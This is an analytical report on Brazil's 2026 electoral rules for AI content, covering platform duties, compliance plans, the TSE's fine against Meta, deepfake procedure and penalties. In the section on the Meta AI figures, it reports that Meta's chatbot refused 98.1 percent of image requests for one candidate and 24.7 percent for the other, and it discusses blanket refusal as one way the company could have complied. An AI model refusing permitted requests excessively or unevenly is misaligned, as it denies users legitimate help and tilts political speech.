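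For the most serious crimes, the electoral rules can be harsher on platforms than the 2025 ruling. Under that ruling, a platform with adequate general precautions is not liable for one unlawful post that slips through. Boselli and colleagues noted that the March amendment does not mention systemic failure or distinguish it from isolated mistakes. Article 9-D has referred to platforms' "duty of care" since 2024, but article 9-E makes them liable for failing to remove particular content. A platform with a good system could therefore still be liable for leaving a single deepfake online.

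The Supreme Federal Court also kept the old court-order rule for email and private messaging, where the company doesn't influence what people see. The TSE did not adopt that distinction, but this matters less because the advertising rules don't cover individuals' private messages.

### Compliance plans

Article 125-B, also added in March, requires platforms to explain in advance how they will meet these duties. Each platform's plan must list its measures for each relevant provision, set indicators that the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral can measure at regular intervals, and give deadlines and expected results. Court records show that Nunes Marques credited the idea for these plans in particular to his colleagues Gilmar Mendes, Villas Bôas Cueva and Azevedo Marques.

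Nunes Marques, the court's president, set out the details in the TSE's *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026), published in the court's gazette on 30 July. Besides safeguards against recommendations, the plans had to include ways of stopping chatbots from producing false content or spreading political violence against women, according to Correio do Povo's *TSE afrouxa regras para big techs em nova versão de portaria*. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE afrouxa regras para big techs em nova versão de portaria* (2026) reported that the final order was looser than an earlier draft and concentrated decisions in Nunes Marques's hands.

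In March, Boselli and colleagues identified a possible gap in Article 125-B. It makes a plan a condition for selling campaign boosting, and they concluded that a platform that sold no boosting would not need a plan. A company could then announce that it refused political advertisements, file no plan and still run the advertisements, whether carelessly or deliberately. They cited TikTok, which bans political advertisements but failed an outside test of that ban before the 2024 United States election.

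The July order closed most of this gap by tying the duty to a company's number of users in Brazil, according to Sacchitiello's *TSE exige documentação de big techs sobre Eleições* (2026). OpenAI filed a plan although it doesn't sell paid campaign promotion. But the main penalty still works only against companies that do. The TSE can withdraw a platform's accreditation to offer paid campaign promotion if the platform files no plan or the court finds its plan unfit. MidiaNews' *TSE aperta fiscalização de big techs; tempo e equipe são gargalos* (2026) identified Meta as one of the few companies this could affect. Google stopped accepting political advertisements in Brazil in 2024, so the penalty would not affect it.

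Eleven platforms, including X Brasil and OpenAI, sent documents to the court, according to *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026). Mendes found that the plans mentioned labels for AI content and ways to avoid recommending candidates. The number of filings doesn't show how many companies ignored the order, because services with fewer than five million users had no general duty to file.

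Boselli and colleagues had also worried that the plans could become a formality because article 125-B did not require anyone to publish them. In July, the TSE compromised by requiring companies to disclose their procedures but letting them protect trade secrets, according to Macia's *TSE impõe regras a Big Techs para plano de conformidade eleitoral* (2026). Companies could also keep data about their AI systems confidential, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda big techs explicarem moderação de conteúdo eleitoral* (2026).

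The timetable was a bigger weakness than the secrecy. The plans were due on 16 August, the day campaigning began, so the TSE had to read long technical documents during the campaign. It could ask for more data and order changes, but any correction risked coming too late. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, in an article republished by MidiaNews, reported that the court did not answer when asked how many people would review the plans. André Boselli of ARTIGO 19 told the paper that the scheme could be a laboratory for Brazil and the world, but doubted that companies could carry it all out in this election. The final reports, due nearly eight weeks after the runoff, are mainly useful for preparing for the next election.

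### The July agreements

Before issuing the order, the TSE also sought voluntary cooperation. On 16 July (Richter, 2026, *Eleições*), seven platforms signed memoranda of understanding with the court: Google, Kwai, LinkedIn, Meta, Telegram, TikTok and X. The AI companies Anthropic, ElevenLabs and OpenAI joined the court's permanent programme against disinformation, and the court expected Microsoft to formalise a partnership within days. *TSE firma cooperação com big techs e empresas de IA* (Kaucz, 2026) reported that the meeting lasted about 15 minutes and that only Nunes Marques spoke.

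He asked the companies to get better at identifying AI content and fake profiles. Some of his colleagues had thought the platforms were doing too little, especially about fake nude images. He also told the companies that the court did not want to limit criticism or set an official version of disputed subjects, and that cooperation would never replace the court's own decisions.

The specific promises were mostly about sending voters to official information. *Eleições 2026: TSE fecha acordos com big techs* (Gusmão, 2026) lists them by platform. TikTok agreed to build an election information centre and attach an "election label" to related posts, which links to official information and is separate from the AI notice that campaigns must add. X promised to show prompts on its home page and in election searches, and to keep an email channel for complaints from the TSE. Telegram agreed to an official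 TSE bot. Meta offered election messages across its apps, access to WhatsApp's business tools, a channel for reporting mass messaging and its public ad library. LinkedIn's promises focused on journalism, transparency and fake accounts.

Little of this deals with AI-made campaign material. A prompt on X's home page, for example, may help voters find their polling stations, but it doesn't remove cloned voices. The commitments were also easy to qualify. X Brasil agreed with the TSE to cooperate "within its technical and commercial possibilities". Such agreements were familiar by 2026. *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026), a study from IDP, a Brazilian research university, examines those from the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections. The agreements are probably useful in practice because they give the court a direct line to each company, which saves time when a forged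 video is spreading.

In August the court also created an advisory council, though the decisions that bound platforms remained with the judges and the court's president.

### When a platform removes a lawful post

The March amendment requires platforms that remove content under one of the four boosting exceptions to tell the user why and let the user challenge the decision. The user can also ask a court to restore the post by showing that it was lawful.

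During the court's consultation, the research institute IRIS (2026) asked the court to align the election rules with due process in content moderation. Boselli and colleagues, who include IRIS researchers, welcomed the result as the first of its kind in Brazilian election law but thought it too narrow, and wanted fuller duties covering how platforms moderate content. The narrow scope matters a great deal for AI material. If a platform removes someone's *unpaid* cartoon as an unlabelled deepfake, the removal falls outside the four exceptions, so that person has no clear right under these paragraphs to a reason or an internal appeal.

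The right to go to court closely follows a passage on the gravest crimes in the Supreme Federal Court's 2025 ruling. In that passage, the justices also said that a platform owes no compensation when a judge restores a post. The TSE left out this exemption. If a candidate lost a lawful video in the last week of the campaign, getting it back after polling day would be of little use, but the candidate could at least try to claim damages.

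Accounts have somewhat stronger protection than individual posts. Under the new article 38-A, a court may remove a fake, anonymous or automated profile used repeatedly to commit electoral crimes or spread falsehoods that the electoral courts have recognised as such. The people behind the profile must be able to defend themselves, and a judge who suspends a profile must state for how long. On their own initiative, platforms may delete only fake or automated profiles. But article 9-E also makes platforms liable for failing to take down accounts, and doesn't limit this to fake ones. Boselli and colleagues asked which rule applies to a real person who keeps posting banned material. Article 38-A should prevail for deleting a whole profile, because it deals specifically with profile removal, and the platform can still remove the individual posts.

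### Does liability encourage excessive removal?

A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful video, but usually loses only a little traffic and annoys a user if it removes a lawful one. The safest policy is therefore to remove anything that might be unlawful, and in an election much of that material is political criticism. In *Portaria do TSE pode incentivar remoção preventiva de conteúdos*, Rechmann and Ramalho (2026) make a related objection that, under the compliance plans, a company that has to show the court measurable results may remove posts pre-emptively to look efficient.

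AI content makes the problem worse because a moderator has to decide whether somebody used AI, whether the post is campaign advertising, whether the edit is exempt from labelling, and whether an unlabelled post needed a label. Automatic detectors still make many mistakes, and a moderator may have only a few minutes to judge how realistic the content is, a subject on which the court's seven judges disagreed for weeks.

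Defenders can reply that waiting for a judge also does harm, because the victim of a forgery suffers in the meantime, especially in the last days before the vote. Platforms also choose which posts to recommend and make money from the attention, so it is reasonable to expect them to deal with harm they know about. They were removing posts under their own terms of use long before 2024, often with less explanation than the TSE now requires for boosted content.

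The reply is convincing for copies of material that a court has already condemned, since a judge has made the difficult decision, and for crude forgeries such as a fake withdrawal from the race. It is much weaker for satire and for unlabelled posts by ordinary supporters, where a platform's mistake silences lawful speech and a few hours' delay does less damage. The court could have made platforms liable for disputed criticism only after a court order, much as the Supreme Federal Court did for offences against honour. It could also have reduced the incentive to over-remove by extending the right to notice and appeal to every AI post that a platform takes down, and by judging compliance plans partly on how many removals users got reversed.

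## What happened when a coalition took Facebook to the court?

In October 2026 Lula's coalition, Brasil Pronto pra Mais ("Brazil Ready for More"), told the TSE that Facebook and Instagram were showing its posts to fewer people than they should. It brought the case, Representation 0602746-69.2026, against Facebook Serviços Online do Brasil, the Brazilian company of Facebook's owner, Meta. Flávio Bolsonaro joined as an interested third party. On 10 November the court fined the company 7.5 million reais for how it had handled the court's orders, but did not find that Meta had favoured either candidate.

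### What the coalition alleged

The coalition mainly alleged that Meta selectively limited the reach of its posts and those of others on its side of politics. Some limits are compulsory. Since 2024, platforms have had to exclude campaigns' registered accounts from their recommendations, except for paid boosting. That rule applies equally to all candidates, but it doesn't cover supporters such as a singer or a trade union. At the November hearing, the coalition's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, complained that Meta had stopped recommending posts favourable to Lula (Richter, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*).

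The coalition also complained about advertising. Meta had restricted the campaign's advertising account, and the coalition said it had paid for boosting that Meta never delivered. Only candidates, parties and their alliances may buy election advertisements, but Meta was running them for other buyers, some of whom, Ferraro said, paid from abroad. The coalition also pointed to a network of profiles that it considered inauthentic.

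Two allegations concerned AI directly. The coalition argued that Meta had failed in its duties on labelling synthetic content, and Ferraro mentioned negative advertising made with AI. The coalition also claimed that Meta AI, the company's chatbot and image generator, treated the two candidates differently.

### The seventeen orders

The case moved quickly because only three weeks separated the two rounds. On 10 October the court gave Meta 48 hours to show that it was treating the candidates equally, according to *TSE dá 48h para Meta provar tratamento igual a Lula e Flávio* (2026). Meta replied that the accusation was false and unsupported by objective data (Band's *Meta nega favorecimento à campanha de Flávio Bolsonaro em resposta ao TSE*).

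That did not satisfy the rapporteur, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, a Superior Court of Justice judge who was serving as an assistant judge at the TSE. Maia (2026) reported in *Bellizze, do TSE, proíbe Meta de restringir alcance de posts de candidatos* on 16 October that he had issued an injunction granting part of the coalition's request, with a fine of 500,000 reais for each day of disobedience. The full court unanimously upheld the injunction the same day (Borges, 2026, *TSE referenda liminar de Bellizze e manda Meta dar tratamento igualitário*).

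The injunction contained seventeen orders, which applied until the end of the runoff. The table lists the main ones with Bellizze's November findings, as set out in the official summary of his vote published by the TSE.

| Order | Finding |
|---|---|
| Don't limit either candidacy's distribution, recommendations, search results or metrics, except where the rules allow | Partly met; Meta relied on general statements |
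| Exclude only official campaign profiles and their unpaid posts from recommendations | Met |
| Have a person review restrictions on the campaigns' advertising accounts | Partly met |
| Suspend election advertisements from buyers not entitled to place them | Met late |
| Report on each suspended advertisement | Partly met; about a fifth of the records were incomplete |
| Finish investigating 255 profiles and take down the successor to an account that a court had blocked | Met late |
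| Lift the mistaken restrictions on the coalition's advertising account and deliver the boosting it had paid for | Met |
| Check the labels on 1,204 posts | Met |
| Correct the mechanism for labelling synthetic content | Not proved |
| Remove new synthetic content in the blackout and stop boosting on time | End of boosting not proved |
| Apply the same criterion to both candidates in Meta AI | Partly met |
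| Handle reports from the dedicated complaint channels equally | Partly met; Meta's report left out some channels and later complaints |
| State within 48 hours what it had done to comply | Not met |

Bellizze described these measures as adjustments to Meta's tools that did not interfere with the content of political speech. This is accurate for most of them, but the blackout order required Meta to remove posts based on when they appeared and how they were made, regardless of their message.

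Bellizze based the injunction on the duty of care in article 9-D. That article deals mainly with falsehoods, not with popular posts that reach too few people. He therefore read it broadly, to mean that a platform can damage an election's integrity by distributing true and lawful posts unequally. The idea is sensible, but a platform reading the article in March could not easily have inferred it from the text.

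### What Meta told the court

Meta's first account of its compliance was poor. Some documents were in a foreign language, and records gave times in the Pacific time zone. The company also had not separated the posts it removed on a judge's order from those it removed by choice (Macia, *Meta presta informações ao TSE e nega descumprimento de decisão*, 2026). On Sunday 18 October, a week before the runoff, Bellizze gave Meta 24 hours to prove full compliance; otherwise, the daily fine would rise to 1 million reais (Jornal de Brasília, *TSE dá 24h para Meta comprovar igualdade na distribuição de conteúdo eleitoral*, 2026). Protesters gathered outside Meta's São Paulo office the next day.

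*Ao TSE, Meta nega tratamento desigual entre candidaturas presidenciais* (Pontes, 2026) reports that Meta answered that night. The company denied resisting the injunction and attached a table matching its documents to each order. In a technical note, it said its systems treated content about both candidacies equally, and it explained how. Meta said it had withheld some data to protect users and advertisers unconnected to the case. It compared this with Bellizze's own decision to restrict access to campaign data when Flávio Bolsonaro joined.

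Meta said it had not excluded non-candidates' accounts from recommendations, only posts they published jointly with a candidate, which Instagram calls "collabs". A joint post is a single item shown on two profiles, so Meta could not recommend it from the singer's profile without also recommending it from the candidate's. Bellizze accepted this explanation because the limit applied equally to both campaigns. However, a campaign that relied on joint posts with celebrities would lose more reach than one that didn't.

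Macia reported that, until the runoff, staff would review any automatic restriction on either candidate's advertising account within two hours. Macia also reported that Meta had begun using an "allow list", drawn from the TSE's data, to limit political advertisements to registered candidates, parties and alliances. Bellizze treated Meta as having complied late with the advertising order, and found that it had only partly met its duties to review account restrictions and tell the court about them.

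On 20 October the court heard Meta and both campaigns at a meeting the company had requested (Kusumoto, 2026, *TSE ouve Meta e campanhas de Flávio e Lula sobre distribuição*).

Meta said the problems had separate, innocent causes. ABC News' *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3M for failing to comply with court orders* (2026) listed these as global technical glitches, strict anti-fraud measures and regulatory compliance. Ferraro replied that Meta called everything an error but did not explain why the errors fell on one side. That was a good point if true, since random faults should also have hurt Flávio Bolsonaro. But a campaign looks for faults that hurt itself, so a list compiled by Lula's lawyers would tend to look one-sided either way. A fair comparison needed complete records for both candidates, which is why the injunction demanded reports broken down by candidacy. Flávio Bolsonaro objected to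 a later order managing those reports. Bellizze rejected the objection because someone who joins a case late must accept it as it stands.

### The Meta AI figures

The evidence against Meta included its own data, which showed that before the company made corrections, Meta AI refused 24.7 percent of requests relating to one candidate and 98.1 percent of those relating to the other. The summary of the vote doesn't name the candidates, but Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*, reported that the requests were for images supporting a candidate and that the higher figure was for Lula. The lower figure was for Flávio Bolsonaro.

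Only the company can provide a figure like this, because outside testers can only try their own prompts. The figure is also good evidence of unequal treatment under the chatbot rule's ban on favouritism. Meta had listed that ban in its own guide for campaigns.

The figures do not show why the tool behaved this way. Somebody could have set it up to favour Flávio Bolsonaro, or a filter might have been stricter about images of a sitting president than about images of a senator. The two groups of users may also have asked for different things, although that can hardly explain a gap of 73 percentage points. Bellizze had asked Meta for details of the tool's filters, which might have settled the question, but found its answer incomplete.

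Bellizze's order required Meta to apply the same criterion to both candidates but didn't specify what it should be. Meta could have complied by refusing nearly every request for either man, which would have been safer if it was worried about the chatbot rule. Bellizze accepted that Meta had acted to narrow the gap, but it hadn't proved that the tool now treated the candidates identically.

### Labels and the blackout

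Meta had to check the labels on 1,204 posts already identified in the case and correct the mechanism that labels synthetic content. It checked the posts, but Bellizze, the judge, found no proof that it had corrected the mechanism. The second order mattered more for voters because the mechanism affected everything that campaigns and supporters published next, while the first order covered only known posts. Some of the 1,204 posts may have been labeled correctly, so the figure is not a count of violations.

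The blackout order covered both the removal of new synthetic content and an end to paid boosting in time. In the summary, Bellizze listed the end of boosting among the things Meta had not proved, but made no separate finding on synthetic content. The case therefore provides little evidence of whether Facebook and Instagram applied the ban on new AI content before the runoff and kept new AI videos of the candidates away from voters in the last days.

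### What the court could not establish

Bellizze held that calling Meta's conduct deliberate would require robust proof of intent, which could not be established in this kind of case. The case was a representation, which leaves no room for expert evidence or complicated technical proof, so the coalition had to provide documents at the outset that showed the breach. The judge checked Meta's compliance against the documents in the file, including confidential ones, without a technical investigation. He did not consider himself bound by Meta's claim that it had fulfilled an order.

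That procedure is poorly suited to a claim about reach. To prove that Meta held back Lula's posts, somebody would have to estimate how many people would otherwise have seen them, allowing for differences in followers, formats and posting times. Third parties had tried to measure the difference from outside. In a filing of 6 November, Meta said that those studies overlooked the campaigns' different digital strategies and ignored repeated views of the same video (Richter, 2026, *Meta nega ao TSE distribuição enviesada de conteúdo em campanhas*). Both are reasonable objections to a simple comparison of view counts, but neither would explain the refusals by Meta AI, which don't depend on how well a campaign uses social media.

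The court let the coalition see the documents Meta had filed to prove compliance, except for technical information protected as a business secret. The coalition could view some of the files only at the court's office and could not copy them. Macia reported that the papers explaining how Meta's algorithms distribute posts stayed sealed. The coalition therefore could not check Meta's technical account for flaws, and the judge had no expert to help him assess it.

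The injunction partly made up for this. The coalition couldn't show that Meta had throttled its posts, but once the orders were in force, Meta had to show that it was obeying them. A general assurance of equal treatment was not enough, even though nobody had shown it to be false. The ruling establishes only that Meta did not demonstrate equal treatment, which is a weaker finding than many of Lula's supporters wanted.

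### Platforms' power and the end of the runoff

Bellizze connected this lack of proof to a wider argument about what he called platforms' "informational power". Platforms control how political information circulates through algorithms that outsiders can barely examine, and this affects how voters decide. He saw removing posts and ranking them as complementary forms of the same influence. He concluded that protecting equal opportunity between candidates requires effective ways to audit these systems and check that companies meet their duties.

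The argument makes a persuasive case for auditing, and the Meta AI figures support it, since the gap might never have been discovered without an order to disclose data. It also shows how little information the court had. A judge who needs an audit but receives untranslated reports can fine the company, but he still doesn't know how the algorithm works. Richter reported that after the ruling, civil-society groups said they had written to Lula asking the government to regulate platforms, including through rules on removing content and suspending accounts.

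Bellizze held that there was still something to decide after the runoff on 25 October, although the coalition had asked for equal treatment only until then. He reasoned that the defendant was a platform and that the case also covered whether it had carried out the orders and what should follow if it had not. Otherwise, any company could have avoided a daily fine by stalling until polling day.

### The fine and what came after

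The 7.5 million reais, about $1.3 million, covers nine days. Bellizze charged Meta 500,000 reais a day for 17 to 19 October and 1 million a day for 20 to 25 October. The higher rate began the day after Meta's second answer, so he evidently did not think that answer had fixed the problem. He cited delay, incomplete compliance and a lack of transparency, and criticised Meta for replacing the court's deadlines with its own.

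Meta could fairly object that it paid the full daily rate even though it had met several of the orders in full. Bellizze answered that the fine reflected Meta's conduct towards the injunction as a whole and wasn't calculated order by order. That is defensible, because the missing 48-hour report was meant to let the court check whether the other orders were working while there was still time to act, and a report after the runoff would have been too late for that.

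The coalition had asked for 10 million reais and a finding that Meta had shown contempt for the court. Bellizze refused both. He considered the fine proportionate to the company's means. It equals roughly four minutes of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, which was about $164 billion.

The other six judges, Sérgio Kukina, Estela Aranha, Nauê Bernardo, André Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Kassio Nunes Marques, agreed with him. Mendonça, Toffoli and Nunes Marques had voted in September not to act against Flávio Bolsonaro's party over the convention video. In this case they voted in favour of Lula's coalition, which makes it harder to explain either result by sympathy for one candidate.

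Accounts differ on what remained open. Richter wrote that the fine did not end the case and that the TSE would keep investigating whether Meta had favoured a candidate, with no date for a final judgment. But the vote granted the coalition's request in part, which in a Brazilian court is a decision on the merits, and left the question of intent to a more suitable kind of proceeding. Meta submitted its November filing in several actions opened during the campaign, so the investigation could continue in one of the others.

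The press reports of the ruling mentioned no appeal. The Constitution makes TSE decisions of this kind final unless they conflict with it, so Meta would need a constitutional argument to take the fine to the Supreme Federal Court.

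## How are AI cases proved, decided and punished before the vote?

The Facebook case was unusually large. Most complaints about AI concern a single post, and the complainant mainly wants it taken down before people vote. Complainants usually file a representation, a fast procedure that gives both sides little time to prove anything.

### From complaint to removal

Candidates, parties, federations, coalitions and electoral prosecutors may file a representation. A party in a coalition for a race normally has to act through it. Voters can't file one, but they can report a suspicious video to prosecutors or through Pardal, the electoral courts' app for tip-offs. A singer whose voice a campaign has cloned is in the same position unless she is a candidate, though she can sue separately in the civil courts.

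Whether a case starts in the TSE or in a regional court, one judge normally gives the first decision. The complainant has to submit evidence at the outset and give the exact web address of the post. After that, the deadlines are short:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Defence | 48 hours |
| Prosecutors' opinion | 1 day |
| Judge's decision | 24 hours |
| Appeal to the full court | 24 hours |
| Reply to the appeal | 24 hours |
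| Full court's decision | 48 hours |

These add up to about eight days, counting weekends during the campaign, though courts sometimes take longer. A video can go viral in that time, so the most important order is usually the injunction (*liminar*), which a judge can grant before hearing the other side. The complainant must show that the claim is probably right and that waiting would cause harm. A platform normally gets at least 24 hours to remove the post, though a judge can shorten this in exceptional circumstances. The full court may then review the injunction and confirm or lift it.

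Borges, in *A possibilidade de remoção de conteúdos desinformativos pelas plataformas digitais*, concluded that the electoral courts have fast tools, but that social media moves too quickly for rulings to be enough. This is a good reason to make platforms remove clear violations themselves, but a weaker reason to speed up the courts further, since the accused already has only two days to answer.

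### When a judge acts without a complaint

Electoral judges also have *poder de polícia* (police power), which lets them stop unlawful campaigning on their own initiative. Online, they may generally use it against posts that are unlawful in their form or means of distribution, but not against posts that are objectionable only for their message. A judge can therefore order the removal of an AI jingle that lacks its opening notice without waiting for a complaint. Somebody has to file a complaint before a judge can act against a post for accusing a candidate of taking a bribe.

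The main exception is for falsehoods about the voting machines, the electoral courts or the election process. In its 2024 training slides, TRE-MT called these "anti-system" disinformation and taught that judges can stop them by administrative order. Judges must follow the TSE's full-court rulings on these subjects. The March amendment also requires them to consult the TSE's repository of decisions, which the TSE (2026) announced in July is open to the public. If the TSE has already ruled that a video of a rigged voting machine is false, a local judge doesn't have to investigate it again.

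Deepfakes are harder to classify. The ban looks like a rule about form because it applies even if the message is true, but since September a judge also has to assess how realistic the content is and whether its purpose is to harm or favour a candidacy. The accused should have a chance to reply on both questions.

Judges can order content removed on their own initiative, but they can't impose fines that way. A long-standing TSE rule bars them from opening a case in order to fine someone, because the same person would then be both accuser and judge. They can refer the matter to prosecutors, who decide whether to file a representation.

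### Why there is little room for experts

In an ordinary civil case, once a judge appoints an expert, the parties have 15 days to submit questions and name their own technical assistants. The expert then examines the material and writes a report, which the parties can dispute. The first-round campaign lasted only seven weeks. A representation has no stage for expert examination, which is also why the Facebook case left the question of intent open.

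Judges therefore rely mostly on what they can see and hear, and on context. They can tell without forensic tests, for example, that Barack Obama did not endorse a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza. Context can also expose other kinds of forgery. Two days before the 2024 municipal vote, Pablo Marçal, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo, published a forged medical report linking his rival Guilherme Boulos to cocaine. The doctor named in the report had died in 2022. A judge ordered the report's removal the day after Marçal published it. The hardest cases are probably recordings of private conversations, where the sound is poor and the only witnesses have reasons to lie.

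Article 9-J, added in March, lets electoral courts make agreements with universities and other institutions that employ specialists in digital forensics and AI. Boselli and colleagues welcomed this because realistic AI material is becoming harder to check, and expected the agreements to produce faster and better-reasoned decisions. Candidates and parties may still choose their own experts from elsewhere.

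The article does not extend any deadline. A laboratory would be most useful if it were on call to give judges a short preliminary opinion within hours, and saved full examinations for slower lawsuits. Even specialists can't just report an AI detector's score. Boselli and colleagues warned that these tools have high error rates and are especially unreliable as the only evidence.

### Shifting the burden of proof

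Normally, the person who makes a complaint must prove it. Under article 9-I, a judge can reverse this in a representation about synthetic content if proving digital manipulation would place an excessive burden on the complainant. The accused must then prove that the content is lawful, by showing how and at which stages of production AI was used, and that the information in it is true.

This makes sense when the accused made the content. A campaign knows which software its designers used and can produce the project files and the agency's invoices, while the person in the video has only the finished clip.

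Shifting the burden of proof makes much less sense for somebody who shared or remixed a video. Boselli and colleagues pointed out that such a person may have no access to the original production process. People who make simple edits on a phone don't usually create auditable records, and many popular AI tools don't keep verifiable logs. A judge should be slow to shift the burden onto anyone who did not make the material.

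### If a genuine recording is called a fake

Suppose a candidate publishes a phone recording ten days before the vote in which the state's governor, who is running for re-election, tells donors he will close a hospital after the election. The recording is genuine, but the governor says it is a voice clone and files a legal complaint (representação). He argues that nobody can prove cloning from a compressed audio file, so the judge should shift the burden of proof to the candidate.

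If the judge agrees, the publisher has to explain at which stages AI was used. The true answer is "none", which is very hard to document. The best evidence would be the phone with the original file and its date and device data. The publisher could add a signed statement from the person who made the recording, or records showing that the governor was in the room. A copy forwarded through a messaging app is weaker evidence because the app may have removed some of the data. Naming the person who recorded the governor could get her fired if she works for him.

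Using AI to reduce noise and make the voices clearer counts as improving quality, so the publisher would not need a label. But it would complicate his defence, because he would have to describe the edit to the judge. The governor could cite the edit as a sign of manipulation, so the publisher should keep the untreated file.

Article 9-I also requires proof that the information is true. For a leaked recording, this should mean proof that the governor said the words, not that he will close the hospital. Otherwise, nobody could safely publish a recording of a politician's private promises.

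Before shifting the burden of proof, a careful judge would also want the governor to offer something, such as a suspicious cut in the audio or evidence that he was elsewhere. The article doesn't explicitly require this. It applies to cases about synthetic content, but here the parties dispute whether the content is synthetic.

Boselli and colleagues called article 9-I well intentioned, but warned that campaigns could abuse it by challenging authentic material and burdening their opponents with costly or impossible proof. The article's safeguard is that the judge must give reasons for shifting the burden. Those reasons help the publisher to appeal, but the requirement adds little, because the Constitution already requires judges to give reasons for every decision. An appeal also takes several days, and the recording may be offline in the meantime.

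The Code of Civil Procedure also lets judges shift the burden of proof, but not if that would make a party's task impossible or excessively difficult. Electoral judges use the Code to fill gaps in their own rules, so the publisher could rely on this limit. If judges apply the limit consistently, most of the critics' worst cases should not happen. The TSE could have made that outcome more certain by putting the limit in article 9-I.

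### Removals, fines and suspended profiles

The penalties come from the propaganda resolution, the general statute on elections and other electoral laws:

| Measure | Amount or duration | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Until a court lifts the order | Unlabelled AI content, deepfakes, breaches of the blackout |
| Daily fine | Set by the judge | Disobeying a court order |
| Fine for early campaigning | 5,000 to 25,000 reais, or the cost of the advertising if higher | Campaigning before 16 August |
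| Fine for unlawful online campaigning | 5,000 to 30,000 reais, or double the amount spent if higher | Breaches of certain statutory rules on internet campaigning |
| Profile suspension | A period the judge must state | Breaches of electoral law by means of the profile |
| Criminal penalty | Two months to a year of detention, or a fine | Knowingly spreading falsehoods about parties or candidates in campaign advertising |
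| Loss of candidacy or office | Also an eight-year ban from running | Serious abuse |

The resolution sets no specific fine for a missing label, so a judge who wants to fine a campaign must link the missing label to a breach of the statute, such as early campaigning. Ordering the content removed is simpler because the resolution provides for it directly.

The ordinary fines are too small to deter a major campaign. In 2022, a presidential candidate could spend almost 89 million reais in the first round, so the top online fine of 30,000 reais was about 0.03 percent of the limit. The same fine would be a much heavier burden for a candidate for state deputy. Daily fines can be far higher, but a campaign avoids them by obeying the order. A well-funded campaign could reasonably decide that a few days of attention are worth risking a fine.

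Suspending a profile is harsher because it also blocks lawful posts. After Marçal published the forged medical report, the judge suspended his Instagram profile for 48 hours, including election day.

### Can a candidate lose office over AI content?

Under paragraph 2 of article 9-C, a breach of the article counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and the person responsible loses their candidacy or elected office. Unlabelled material and breaches of the blackout can lead to an inquiry under the same paragraph. Read alone, the paragraph suggests that a single deepfake is enough for this penalty.

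The fast representation cannot remove anyone from office, so a complainant seeking removal has to bring a separate electoral investigation, known by its Portuguese initials as an AIJE. A federal statute requires the court to consider how serious the circumstances were. One badly made TikTok video probably would not be serious enough, but dozens of cloned endorsements paid for by a campaign in the final week might be. The investigation also allows witnesses and expert reports, so the agreements with universities would be more useful there.

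The best precedent is the case of Fernando Francischini, a state deputy from Paraná, though it does not involve AI. In 2021, when he had already served most of his term, the TSE removed him for falsely claiming in a live broadcast on election day in 2018 that voting machines were rigged. Nunes Marques suspended the ruling at the Supreme Federal Court in 2022, but his colleagues restored it within days.

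It is unclear whether any court has imposed this penalty over AI content. The best-known cases ended in removals, fines or no punishment. Evandro Leitão, for example, narrowly won the 2024 election in Fortaleza, but the case over his fake celebrity endorsements was a representation and could not have removed him from office. For the 2026 election, candidates and parties can open an investigation until the courts certify the winners, so a decision on AI content could come long after the new terms begin.

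### How many cases there were

Researchers at IDP's observatory on elections and technology worked with Jusbrasil, which runs a large database of Brazilian court records, to count electoral court rulings on deepfakes. They found 403 rulings since 2020 and an increase of 356 percent in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026).

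An increase of 356 percent means about four and a half times as many decisions. At most about 330 of the 403 decisions can date from 2026, even if the comparison is with all earlier years combined. The significance of the increase depends on the base year. A large increase over 2025 would be unsurprising because Brazil held no regular elections that year, but the same increase over 2024 would suggest a real change.

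The two figures don't show how often complainants won or how many fake videos there were. One video can lead to an injunction, a final ruling and an appeal, while another may spread widely without anyone going to court. A count of decisions that discuss deepfakes may also include some in which the judge found no deepfake.

AI disputes were a small part of a larger increase in cases about online campaigning. Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, counted 9,571 cases about disinformation and unlawful digital campaigning by 1 October, up from about 3,400 in the same period of 2022. Their share of all election cases rose from 4.1 to 11.4 percent. If the shares and counts cover the same periods, total election cases barely changed, from roughly 83,000 in 2022 to 84,000 in 2026, and far more of them were about the internet. Most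 of the disinformation and digital campaigning cases involved unlawful advertising on social media or elsewhere online, including complaints about boosting.

In late September, *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) described a project that had found new interpretations of the AI rules and difficulties in applying them. The courts had already struggled with the rules in 2024. Those elections were municipal, so local judges decided cases first and regional courts heard the appeals. *Construindo Consensos* (Junquilho, Silveira and colleagues, 2024) collected the regional courts' rulings on deepfakes.

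Some of the difficult cases involved satire. In Maranhão, the regional court had to rule on an AI-altered satirical video from the town of Icatu. Leitão had also called his video a joke, and the TSE's full court did not settle his case until May 2026, about a year and a half after the election. The fast procedure can remove a video within days, but campaigns may wait much longer to learn which interpretation of the rules is correct.

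### The football video

On 13 June 2026 Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy from the Workers' Party, posted an Instagram video of an imaginary football match. Lula's team, which included Farias, beat a team of opponents that included Flávio Bolsonaro. In the caption, Farias wrote that Lula was thrashing the "famílicia", a pun on "family" and "militia", and linked his opponents to organised crime. The video had about 30,600 views by the time the Liberal Party complained.

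Besides removal of the post, the party wanted the platform to block copies by their hash, a digital fingerprint that identifies identical files, and the court to warn other platforms. André Mendonça granted only part of the request. According to the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), he ordered Farias and Instagram to remove the post within 24 hours and ordered Farias not to republish it without a clear AI notice. Disobeying would bring a daily fine, but he did not set the amount.

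Mendonça objected to the video because it showed realistic images of real politicians without a visible notice, not because of its football metaphor or insults. He wrote that satire and exaggeration are part of political debate, and that Farias could keep criticising the Bolsonaro family. But people often watch short clips without context or much attention, so the playful tone did not remove the risk of confusion. He reached this view on a preliminary viewing and referred only to the "apparent" use of AI. That was enough for a temporary order, but it would be weak evidence for a final ruling if Farias denied using AI.

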